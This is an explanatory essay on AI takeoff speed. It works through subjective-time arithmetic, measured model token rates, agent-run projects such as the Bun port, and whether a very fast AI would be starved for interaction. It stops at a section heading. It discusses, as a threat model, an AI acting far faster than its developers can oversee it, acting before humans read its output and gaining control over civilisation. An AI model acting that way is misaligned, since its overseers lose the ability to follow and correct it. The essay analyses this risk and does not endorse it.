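# Hard or gradual takeoff: interaction speed and human oversight when an AI runs far faster than its developers

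## What takeoff means, and what a millionfold speed-up would be like

*Takeoff* means the passage from artificial intelligence (AI) of roughly human ability to AI far beyond human ability. People who expect a takeoff still disagree about how long it would last. Governments, companies and researchers would have time to notice and repair a mistake if it took decades, but not if it took a weekend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists the speed of takeoff among the main points of disagreement among forecasters.

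Suppose engineers build a system that is as capable as a competent person, but no more so, and thinks a million times faster than they do. This raises two opposite worries. The first is that most of the speed would be wasted, because the system would spend nearly all its time waiting for engineers, experiments and computer programs. In the ten minutes an engineer takes to answer a question, the system could have done years of thinking. The second worry is that nobody could follow what the system did. In the five minutes an engineer takes to fetch a coffee, it could do about as many hours of thinking as a person does in a forty-year career, and people would learn of its decisions long after it had acted on them.

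Both worries appear in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), a paper on the consequences of ever faster computation. Sandberg observes that the slowest participant in any exchange sets the pace, and that the physical world is slow relative to a fast controller. He also treats the gap between the speed of machines and the speed of human control as a serious danger. These points are compatible because a system could wait centuries of its own time for a chemist's result and, in the same afternoon, send a great many instructions to other computers before anyone had read the first.

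The statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines in 1965, and the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff considered the time scale of such a process in 1985. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the figure of a million in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did.

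### Hard and gradual takeoff

A *hard takeoff* lasts minutes to months, too short for institutions to respond. A *gradual takeoff* lasts years or decades. Writers also call a hard takeoff "fast" and a gradual one "soft" or "slow". The textbook published by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, notes that "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "FOOM" (slang for a sudden explosion of ability) are often used as synonyms.

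The best-known time ranges for takeoff come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom measures takeoff from when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence to when a machine is radically superintelligent. In between come the *crossover*, when the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement, and a later point when a single system matches the capability of all human civilisation. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* finds his argument unconvincing.

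The bands matter because each allows a different human response. In a slow takeoff, as Sandberg restates the scheme, society has ample time for considered action, while in a fast one events move faster than people can make decisions. The middle band is the most interesting for planners because there may be no time for deep deliberation, but people can still carry out measures they prepared beforehand. A takeoff lasting a month, for example, could be manageable for an engineering team with a rehearsed shutdown procedure but hopeless for a legislature that has yet to draft a bill.

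An older definition comes from LessWrong, the online forum where much of the early debate took place. *AI takeoff*, an entry in the forum's former wiki, defines a soft takeoff as one in which an AI improves itself over years or decades, and a hard takeoff as one in which it expands its abilities in minutes, days or months. The entry says a takeoff might be soft because the learning algorithm demands more than the hardware can deliver, or because the AI relies on feedback from the real world, which has to play out in real time. If a system must learn from events that take a year, a faster processor does not shorten the wait. The forum's current entry, *AI Takeoff*, keeps both definitions and adds an endpoint, at which the AI is capable enough to control the fate of civilisation.

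These schemes do not match exactly. A three-month takeoff is hard by the forum's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, and Bostrom's labels do not cover the weeks between "days" and "months". The endpoints also differ, since an AI might surpass every human expert some time before it could control anything important. Two people may therefore expect the same course of events and still answer differently when asked whether takeoff will be fast.

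Another definition is based on economic growth instead of AI capabilities. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a forum post that compares rival usages, attributes it to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, far above anything in the economic record, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be a drastic change by ordinary standards. The post also notes that output might never double in a single year, which neither definition covers, and labels this view "no takeoff".

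Statisticians could apply the economic test without settling what intelligence is, but it can give a different result from the other definitions. If weaker AI systems transformed industry over several years, and one of their successors then went from human level to far beyond it in a week, the takeoff could be "slow" by Christiano's test and "fast" by Bostrom's. From here on, "slow" and "fast" refer to how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. Whether ability arrives in small steps or in a jump is a separate dispute with its own arguments.

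### Faster, better, or more of them

The thought experiment keeps the system's ability at the human level and changes only its speed. When people talk loosely about machines that are "more intelligent than people", they often confuse speed with two other advantages, the quality of the thinking and the number of thinkers. Bostrom's book has a name for each. A *speed superintelligence*, in the definition that EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* takes from him, can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, whether or not it does other work faster than they do. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that work together.

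Vinge had distinguished speed from quality two decades earlier. He called a mind that only thinks fast "weakly superhuman" and kept "strong superhumanity" for something more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach even one human insight in a thousand years of canine life. The example is a good argument that speed can't replace quality without limit. It is a weaker argument against the millionfold engineer, because people can already do science and mathematics, and an insight that takes a person thirty years is within reach of a human-quality mind that has thirty years to work. But nobody has worked on a problem for nine hundred years, so we can't tell from the record of human thinkers whether a single human-quality mind would keep making progress for that long or get stuck repeating itself. Vinge guessed that his weakly superhuman entity would burn out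 within a few weeks of outside time.

How much extra people help, compared with extra speed, depends on how far they can divide the task. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on these forms, gives the example of searching for a single fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only somewhat sooner than one would, depending on luck and on how well they divide the search. The guide also notes that large organisations move slowly compared with their members. When somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, one employee reacts, at the speed of one employee, using procedures that the company applied its greater intelligence to over the preceding months or years.

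Computer science has a precise version of this point, which Sandberg explains using the example of adding a list of numbers. One processor adds N numbers in time proportional to N. N processors can add neighbouring pairs simultaneously, then add pairs of those sums, and so on until one total is left. This takes time proportional to the logarithm of N, so 1,024 numbers need ten rounds instead of 1,023 successive additions. Other calculations cannot be divided this way. To simulate three bodies moving under one another's gravity, a computer needs the result of each step before it can begin the next. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another is the *critical path*, and adding processors cannot make the job take less time than that path.

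Greater speed shortens the steps of the critical path themselves, provided that they consist of thinking. The guide to Bostrom's chapter therefore infers that a speed superintelligence can do at least as well as a comparable collective one. A possible exception is that members of a group bring different knowledge and approaches, but the guide answers that a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a system that has spent a century on one approach may not find it easy to start afresh.

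Running a mind faster and running more minds both take computing power. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning about *emulations*, detailed computer simulations of particular human brains. An emulation that runs twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. On these assumptions, an owner could use the same computing power to run one mind at a thousand times human speed or a thousand minds at human speed, though the thousand would need far more memory. Which is worth more depends on the task. A thousand minds can telephone a thousand suppliers in one morning. A single fast mind can finish a long proof before lunch, but it gains almost nothing when a supplier takes an hour to ring back.

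Takeoff requires ability to keep growing, so none of these advantages is itself a takeoff. A system that ran a million times faster than a person but stayed at human quality would have made one leap in speed and might then stop improving. Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could in time lead to the others. A fast mind, for instance, could use its extra thinking time to design a better one. How quickly it could do so depends on how much of the work is thinking rather than waiting.

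### The arithmetic of subjective time

The *speed-up factor* is the number of times faster than a person a system does the same thinking. *Subjective time* is clock time multiplied by that factor, and it measures how much thinking fits into an interval:

subjective time = clock time × speed-up factor

The speed-up factor compares the system's speed only with that of people. If everything sped up equally, nothing would change, as Sandberg remarks, so the effects come entirely from what stays slow.

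| Clock time | Subjective time at 10× | At 50× | At 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute (a short program runs) | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.9 years |
| 10 minutes (a colleague replies) | 1 hour 40 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 19 years |
| 8 hours (the developers sleep) | 3.3 days | 16.7 days | about 900 years |
| 1 week (a laboratory test) | 10 weeks | 50 weeks | about 19,000 years |
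| Clock time for one subjective year | 36.5 days | 7.3 days | 32 seconds |

At a factor of 10, a colleague who replies in ten minutes seems to take an hour and forty, which is an ordinary delay in an office, and a night's absence amounts to a long weekend. At 50, the same reply seems to take a full working day, and the developers return each morning to more than two weeks of new work. A manager with good summaries and some discipline could cope with that. At a million, office life is no longer a useful comparison. Each row also illustrates both worries. At a million, the developers' night is nine centuries in which the system gets no answer and the developers see none of its thinking.

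The table counts every hour because a machine need not sleep. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 4,000 years to match the eight million hours that the system fits into one night. Bostrom's estimate that an emulation with a millionfold speed-up does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day is therefore conservative. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the passage, which also describes an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed. It writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and watches a friend's dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours. The thesis estimate is about right, because four hours at that speed come to four and a half years. The teacup estimate is a little high, because a fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, or just over an hour of subjective time.

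Communication over distance would also seem much slower to such an AI. *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a LessWrong post about minds at these speeds, calculates that at a factor of a million, light covers only 300 metres per subjective second, about the speed of a jet airliner. The other party would have to be within 150 metres for a reply to arrive within one subjective second. The post estimates that reaching a distant website would take a subjective day or two, though its own figure of 200 to 300 milliseconds for delays around the world implies between two and three and a half days. It compares this to the age before the telegraph, when news travelled far more slowly than people could think of things to say.

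Several readers objected to the post's assumption that machines would have human impatience, and said that an AI with a reason to communicate could pause until the answer came. They are right that a fast system need not suffer from the wait, but this doesn't change the numbers. A system that pauses for nineteen subjective years isn't using its speed during that time.

The figure of a million comes from comparing components. A neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second, so by the post's estimate, one second of human thought takes about a thousand sequential steps. An electronic circuit running at a billion cycles a second could complete a thousand steps in a millionth of a second. This calculation assumes that engineers can copy the brain's architecture in circuitry, and that one electronic cycle can do everything the whole brain does in one neural step. Bostrom's comparison, in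 which electronic components are ten million times faster than neurons, is also only about components and doesn't establish how many steps a machine needs for a thought. A language model is not a copy of a brain, so its speed-up factor has to be measured.

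## How fast AI systems actually run

The figure of a million came from comparing neurons with circuits, and the result depends heavily on the speeds used for each. Bostrom reached his ten million using neurons that fire a few hundred times a second and processor clocks that tick a few billion times a second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post that criticises the whole comparison, gives typical firing rates of 1 to 100 times a second. With a clock that ticks a billion times a second, these rates would give a ratio of between ten million and a billion.

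The post's main objection is that a tick of the clock does not correspond to any useful piece of thinking. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the computer passes the text through the model's layers in order, multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices) in each layer. Each token depends on the last one, so the computer has to finish the whole pass before it can start on the next token.

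The post works out how long a pass takes on the A100, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Reading a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. These and other delays add up, so even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication big enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model has around 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, and 200 of these multiplications take 20 milliseconds. This gives 50 tokens a second, or 28 million ticks per token.

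The post goes too far in concluding that there is no meaningful sense in which today's models think faster than people. Its conclusion rests partly on an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough arithmetic to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But arithmetic capacity doesn't measure how soon an answer arrives, and no person writes a thousand words a second. The limit of 50 tokens a second also assumes that the chip is used efficiently. If each multiplication takes the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the same calculation gives about 1,100 tokens a second.

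### Latency, throughput and batching

Companies usually run their models well below top speed because it is cheaper. *Latency* is how long one user waits, and *throughput* is how many tokens the machine produces per second for all users combined. Improving one often worsens the other.

For every pass, the chip must fetch the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training, from memory. This takes about as long for one user as for a hundred. The operator therefore collects requests from many users and computes each user's next token in the same pass, which is called *batching*. Suppose a pass takes 5 milliseconds for one user and 20 milliseconds for a hundred. A user alone on the machine would get 200 tokens a second. In the batch, each user gets only 50, but the machine produces 5,000 a second in total, so each token costs one twenty-fifth as much.

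An operator can also give up throughput to gain speed, by using smaller batches and spreading one copy of the model over more chips. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimates that an operator can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. For k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, and the total amount of thinking falls to a fifth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites this estimate in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024).

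Published speeds also leave out part of the wait. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, a comparison page from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures output speed only after the first piece of text arrives. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, that takes 108 seconds, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, a newsletter issue from DeepLearning.AI. Much of the delay is probably reasoning that the model writes before its visible answer, but a user with a one-line question still waits nearly two minutes.

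### From tokens to a speed-up factor

The fastest leading model with a published rate is a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on chips made by Cerebras. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras, which sells the service, claims speeds of up to 750 tokens a second in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*. She also says the service is 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode, which implies about 68 and 150 tokens a second for those models. Cerebras and the start-up Gimlet Labs have announced a target of 3,000 tokens a second, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud*.

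Turning these rates into a speed-up factor means dividing them by a human rate. Aschenbrenner assumes that people think at 100 tokens a minute. He calls this "just a rough order of magnitude estimate" and suggests checking it against one's own internal monologue. A commenter on the post on clock speeds estimates fast typing at about a word a second. The table also includes common rough figures for speech and reading, with a token taken as three-quarters of an English word.

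| Human activity | Human tokens per second | Factor at 68 tokens/s | Factor at 150 tokens/s | Factor at 750 tokens/s | Factor at 3,000 tokens/s (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (240 words a minute) | 5.3 | 13 | 28 | 140 | 560 |
| Speaking (150 words a minute) | 3.3 | 20 | 45 | 225 | 900 |
| Thinking (Aschenbrenner's assumption) | 1.7 | 40 | 90 | 450 | 1,800 |
| Fast typing (60 words a minute) | 1.3 | 50 | 110 | 560 | 2,250 |

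On this evidence, a model running at ordinary speed is tens of times faster than a person, and the fastest service is hundreds of times faster. The choice of human activity for comparison changes the result by a factor of four, which is acceptable for such a rough estimate.

The larger difficulty is that we do not know how many tokens of text a model needs to match a given amount of human thinking. Aschenbrenner's rate for human thinking comes to 75 words a minute, half the speed of ordinary speech. A chess player can see a mate in two without putting it into words, whereas a model may write several thousand tokens before it finds the same move. But the model also does some of its work inside each forward pass without writing it down. If a model needs ten times as many tokens as Aschenbrenner assumes to match a minute of human thinking, its speed-up factor is a tenth of the one in the table.

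The same error would carry over into Aschenbrenner's estimate of the AI workforce. He estimated that the GPUs available by 2027 could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He divided this by 6,000 tokens per human hour to get roughly 200 million human-equivalents, then set aside half the chips for experiments, which left 100 million. That number measures throughput, so it would be the same whether the chips ran 100 million minds at human speed or one million at a hundred times human speed.

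### Long chains and many copies

Running more copies of a model does not speed up steps that must be done in order. A thousand copies could try a thousand approaches to a proof at once, which helps if the hard part is finding the right approach, but each attempt still takes as long as it would with a single copy.

Most jobs combine steps that must follow one another with steps that workers can share, and *Amdahl's law* gives the most that extra workers can achieve. If a fraction s of the job has to happen in sequence and n workers can share the rest perfectly, then

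speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5 per cent of a job has to be done sequentially, a thousand workers finish it 19.6 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can reach 20 times. People may do the sequential part. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Claims about the growth of AI labour are easy to misread as claims about speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than total human cognitive labour. The comparison is about growth in the total work that all AI systems can do together, and it could be true even if a single model ran at the same speed every year.

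Running many AI agents at once can reduce the clock time that work takes, as an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety research. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. In 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing, they closed 97 per cent of a gap in performance. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of it in a week.

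If the agents shared the 800 hours equally, each ran for 89 hours, or less than four days. If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents put in ten times as many hours and closed about four times as much of the gap, so they were slower per hour than the people. This comparison is rough, because the last part of a gap is often the hardest and the agents' hours probably include time spent waiting for experiments. Still, these totals are not evidence that an agent does research forty times as fast as a person.

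### Whole tasks: Bun and the 30,000 agents

The best-documented large job is the translation of Bun, a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Sumner supervised it. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

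Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's model, how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and a fourth corrected them. About 50 of these workflows ran over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at once. Sumner read their output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, for example, the agents were undoing one another's work with commands that affected the whole project, so he forbade those commands.

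At their peak, the agents rewriting Bun in Rust wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The finished change added just over a million lines, which would take 13 hours at that rate. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the code took about two days and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. None of the new code worked before those fixes. The agents then had to get the program to start, pass its tests on one computer, and pass them again on six combinations of operating system and processor. Each stage depended on the one before.

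The model's computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the job took about a thirtieth of the calendar time, with one engineer in charge instead of three. He reports 19 known regressions (things that worked before the change and failed after it), all since fixed.

If 64 agents ran throughout, they worked about 16,900 hours in total, while three engineers working 2,000 hours a year would work 6,000. The agents were therefore slower than the engineers per hour worked, and the port finished early because many agents worked at once without stopping.

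The token count provides a check on Aschenbrenner's conversion. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, which at 100 tokens a minute would represent 115,000 hours of human thinking, 19 times Sumner's estimate. By Sumner's estimate, the agents used about 1,900 tokens for each minute an engineer would have needed. At that rate, a model producing 68 tokens a second works about twice as fast as an engineer, and one producing 750 works about 23 times as fast. These figures depend on Sumner's guess about the engineers and on a procedure in which two reviewers checked everything, so they could be quite different for another job. For work of this kind, I would still trust them more than the table, because they include the tokens used for drafts, reviews and corrections.

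The agents together wrote an average of about 730 tokens a second over the 11 days, or about 11 each if 64 were always running. A single uninterrupted stream from the fastest commercial service could have produced as much text in that time. The agents must have spent much of their time doing things other than writing, such as reading code or waiting for a program to run.

Bun was also a favourable case, because the agents had an existing program to copy and a test suite with over a million checks that did not depend on the program's language. Few engineering jobs have such a complete definition of success, and a new design has no old program to compare it with. Other migrations have also been fast, however. Anthropic reports in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that individual developers there translated ten packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines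 in a single month.

Anthropic uses agents on a far larger scale in its own research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. If all of those decisions came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds, which is not a superhuman pace. Together they would have made about 370 decisions a second.

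All these workers have not sped up research by a comparable amount. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of METR's estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3. Overall progress also speeds up less than individual work does. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would each have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of overall AI progress.

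### What a factor of a million would require

At Aschenbrenner's figure for the speed of human thought, a millionfold speed-up means about 1.7 million tokens a second, or 0.6 microseconds per token. A model with 200 multiplications in sequence would have 3 nanoseconds for each, or about four clock cycles on an A100. The chip needs about 30 cycles to read from its nearest memory. Under Steinhardt's rule for trading copies for speed, running one such mind would mean giving up about four million copies running at 40 times human speed. The rule can't hold that far on these chips because it leaves out their fixed delays.

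A different kind of hardware might come closer. In the discussion of the post on clock speeds, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models proposed giving every weight its own multiplying circuit, so the machine would not have to fetch weights. A model with 175 billion weights would then need about 310,000 times as many multiplying circuits as the H100, a later Nvidia GPU, contains. Assuming the brain's clock rate is about a thousand ticks a second, the engineer estimated that such a machine could run one to two million times faster than a brain.

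The reply was that a single chip with enough multipliers for a brain-sized network would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to cross one kilometre, so the chip's clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that designers would divide the circuits among thousands of smaller chips connected by optical links, so each chip could keep its fast clock. This is a fair answer about throughput, but it does less for latency, because the signal for one token still has to travel through all the layers before the next token can start.

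The engineer's own worked example allows about ten clock ticks per layer and reaches a factor of a million only with a clock of 6 to 10 billion ticks a second. The H100's clock runs at less than 2 billion, and at that rate the same design would reach roughly 200,000. The engineer also conceded that nobody would want to build it, because slower machines shared by many users earn far more from the same silicon.

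Measured by tokens, speed-up factors in the tens are therefore ordinary today, and factors in the hundreds are on sale to selected customers. Factors in the hundreds may soon stop requiring unusual chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI will run the next Ultrafast model on Nvidia GPUs, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Cerebras stock hits post-IPO low, tumbling 20% for the week*. A factor in the low thousands is an announced target. Anything near a million would need machines built around a single model, at enormous cost, and even the proposed machines would fall short of a million by the proposal's own figures. The million is best treated as a limiting case, useful for seeing which problems grow with speed. Some of these problems are already large at the factors now on sale. For example, when a colleague takes ten minutes to reply, a system running at a factor of 450 waits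 the equivalent of three days.

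## Whether a fast mind would be starved for interaction

Waits of this kind might do more than waste a fast system's time. If a mind learns mainly from what others tell it and from what happens when it acts, long waits also limit how quickly it can become more capable. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A mind gains ability from new information.
2. New information arrives at the pace of the world, when people answer, programs finish and experiments give results.
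3. Speeding up a mind's thinking does not speed up the world.
4. So there is a cap on what faster thinking can achieve, and past a certain point extra speed adds almost nothing.

*Interaction* here means any exchange in which the system has to wait for something outside its own thinking. *Interaction starvation* occurs when a system gets too little new information per unit of subjective time to make use of its speed. The third premise is hard to dispute. The first two hold for some kinds of ability and some kinds of information, so the cap could be much tighter for some jobs than for others.

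### Hutter's three cases

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, treats a mind as an *agent* that receives observations from an *environment* and acts on it. He then asks what changes when the agent, the environment, or both run faster.

If a fast mind and whatever it interacts with speed up at the same rate, their interaction is the same as before but takes less time. Simulated people in a simulated town would not notice that their computer had doubled its speed unless they could see the real world, which would seem to slow down.

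Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. The agent receives more information between actions, so it can make better-informed decisions if it has enough computing power to process that information. In Hutter's example, a worker held up by very slow colleagues would get more done if they responded faster. He expects this benefit to have a limit, because an agent with limited computing power can only search through so much information.

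In the third case, only the agent speeds up, so from its own point of view it is "deprived of information". But it can think for longer about each observation, and Hutter expects this to improve its decisions. He adds that there might be a limit to how much the agent can get out of limited information by thinking.

Whether a fast agent is better or worse off than a slow one depends on which clock we use. Hutter's fast agent makes better decisions per hour of ordinary time. It also makes better decisions per event in the environment, because it puts more thought into each response. It is starved only by its own clock, since each subjective hour brings less new information. Its developers and competitors work in ordinary time, so a starved agent can still be much faster than they are.

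Hutter gives no numbers for his comparison, and he warns that extra computing helps only if the agent's method uses it well. Many AI programs use *anytime algorithms*, which give better answers the longer they run. Some eventually find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined planning problems, but on more realistic problems, especially those that involve learning, they tend to level off before they reach it. A fast agent might therefore run out of useful things to think about long before the next observation arrives.

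### What waiting costs

A short formula gives the size of the cap. Let *w* be the share of a job that a person spends waiting, and let *s* be the speed-up factor. Faster thinking divides the rest of the job by s and leaves the waiting as it was, so

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

This is Amdahl's law again, with waiting as the part that cannot be shortened.

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, with 90 spent thinking and 10 waiting for replies and test results. An AI that thinks 50 times faster does the thinking in 1.8 hours and finishes the job in 11.8, which is 8.5 times faster than the person. An AI that thinks a million times faster does the thinking in a third of a second but still waits 10 hours, so it finishes just under 10 times faster than the person, and the further 20,000-fold increase in thinking speed saves less than two hours.

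The millionfold system spends over 99.99 per cent of its time on this job waiting. It waits more than 1,100 subjective years to do 90 hours of work. Yet it finishes in 10 real hours what would take a person two and a half working weeks.

| Share of the job spent waiting | Overall speed-up at s = 10 | At s = 50 | At s = 450 | At s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 48 | 311 | 999 |
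| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 82 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If waiting takes up a share w of the time a job takes, a mind running s times faster can't speed up the whole job by more than 1/w. It gets at least half the benefit of its speed only if waiting takes up no more than 1/(s − 1) of the time. At a factor of 50, that is about 2 per cent, and many desk jobs might fall within that limit. At a factor of a million, it is about one part in a million, or seven seconds of waiting in a working year of 2,000 hours.

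The Bun rewrite gives a rough idea of how much software agents wait today. Each agent averaged about 11 tokens a second, a sixth of the 68 that an Anthropic model can write without interruption, which suggests that the agents were writing only about a sixth of the time. If a faster model could not have shortened the rest of the time, a model 11 times as fast would have cut the rewrite from 11 days to only a little over nine. The saving would probably have been larger, because the agents spent some of the remaining time reading code, which a faster model would also do more quickly.

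The formula assumes a single job done the way a person would do it, and a fast system can depart from that assumption in two ways. The first is to work on something else while it waits. In the example, a system running at a factor of 50 could stay fully occupied with about seven such jobs, while the millionfold system would need about 111,000. This increases total work but doesn't make any single job finish sooner.

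The other way is to think more and ask less. An engineer who is unsure how a program behaves will usually run it, because that is quicker than working through the code by hand. Suppose the millionfold system could avoid four-fifths of its waits by thinking a thousand times as much. It would wait for 2 hours, think for about five and a half minutes, and finish the job 48 times faster than a person. At a factor of 50, the same exchange would make the job take far longer, since the extra thinking alone would take 75 days. A faster mind can do more thinking to avoid each question, so w is partly a matter of choice. The system can reduce w only as far as thought can replace the missing answers.

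### How much can be learned by thinking

Sometimes thinking can't replace new data at all. Suppose a system has watched 100 tosses of a coin and seen 50 heads. Its estimate of the coin's bias has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and a thousand years of reflection on those tosses won't reduce it. Another 9,900 tosses would bring it down to half a percentage point. Sandberg similarly warns that fast decisions may be no better than slow ones, because the decision-maker has little data to go on.

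In chess, by contrast, the rules determine the best move in every position, so a player who knows them needs only computing time to find it. Hutter points out that searching every line of play to the end would give perfect play, though no feasible computer could finish the search. A chess player can therefore keep improving for a very long time without learning anything new about the world.

Most of science lies between the two. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity. The figure had been in print for 56 years, so at least part of what physicists lacked was thought. But Le Verrier had explained the same figure by proposing an undiscovered planet, and astronomers had to look for it. Thinking can produce several theories that fit the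 existing data, and choosing between them then requires new data.

The first premise gets some support from the views of Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system forms new goals as it gains experience, so its designers cannot settle its character in advance. They have to educate it, much as parents educate a child, and Wang expects people to learn how to do this by working with "baby AGIs" (young artificial general intelligences). A system that got its knowledge and goals from human teachers would have to wait for its lessons, however fast it could think.

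Wang says that intelligence itself comes mainly from a system's design, not from education. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018), which he wrote with two colleagues, distinguishes a system's ability to solve problems at a given moment from the rate at which that ability grows, and reserves the word "intelligence" for the rate. The general learning mechanism is mostly built in, while beliefs and skills come mostly from experience. On this account, a better design lets a system learn more from each experience, but a faster clock does not give it more experiences. Wang and his colleagues also accept that extra computing resources can raise problem-solving ability from any starting point, so his view does not imply that all ability has to come from new information.

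One reader of Muehlhauser's dialogue objected that Wang had no evidence that making a new AI safe would resemble raising a child. Another replied that researchers who copy the brain's algorithms should expect their system to start out like a child. The comparison fits today's language models poorly, because they train on an enormous amount of text before anyone teaches them through conversation.

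Silver and Sutton, two prominent researchers in *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that this library is no longer enough. They accept that imitating people has made AI competent at many tasks, but say it cannot produce discoveries that people have not made. They also believe developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Asking experts to score the system's answers does not remove the limit on discovery, because the system can't learn a strategy whose value the expert fails to see.

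Silver and Sutton's remedy is for systems to learn from the results of their own actions. A language tutor, for example, would learn from its pupils' exam results instead of from an expert's opinion of its lessons. They suggest that an AI that had learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits, while one trained 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such tests, they say, even a sophisticated system becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

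This supports the first premise well in any field where people's present beliefs are wrong in ways that reasoning alone can't detect. It supports the second much less, because experience does not have to be slow. Sutton defines experience as "the data you get when you interact with the world", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). A pupil waits months for an exam, and drug trials take so long that Silver and Sutton think they may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. But interacting with a computer program also produces experience, and the program may respond within milliseconds.

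### Information that arrives at machine speed

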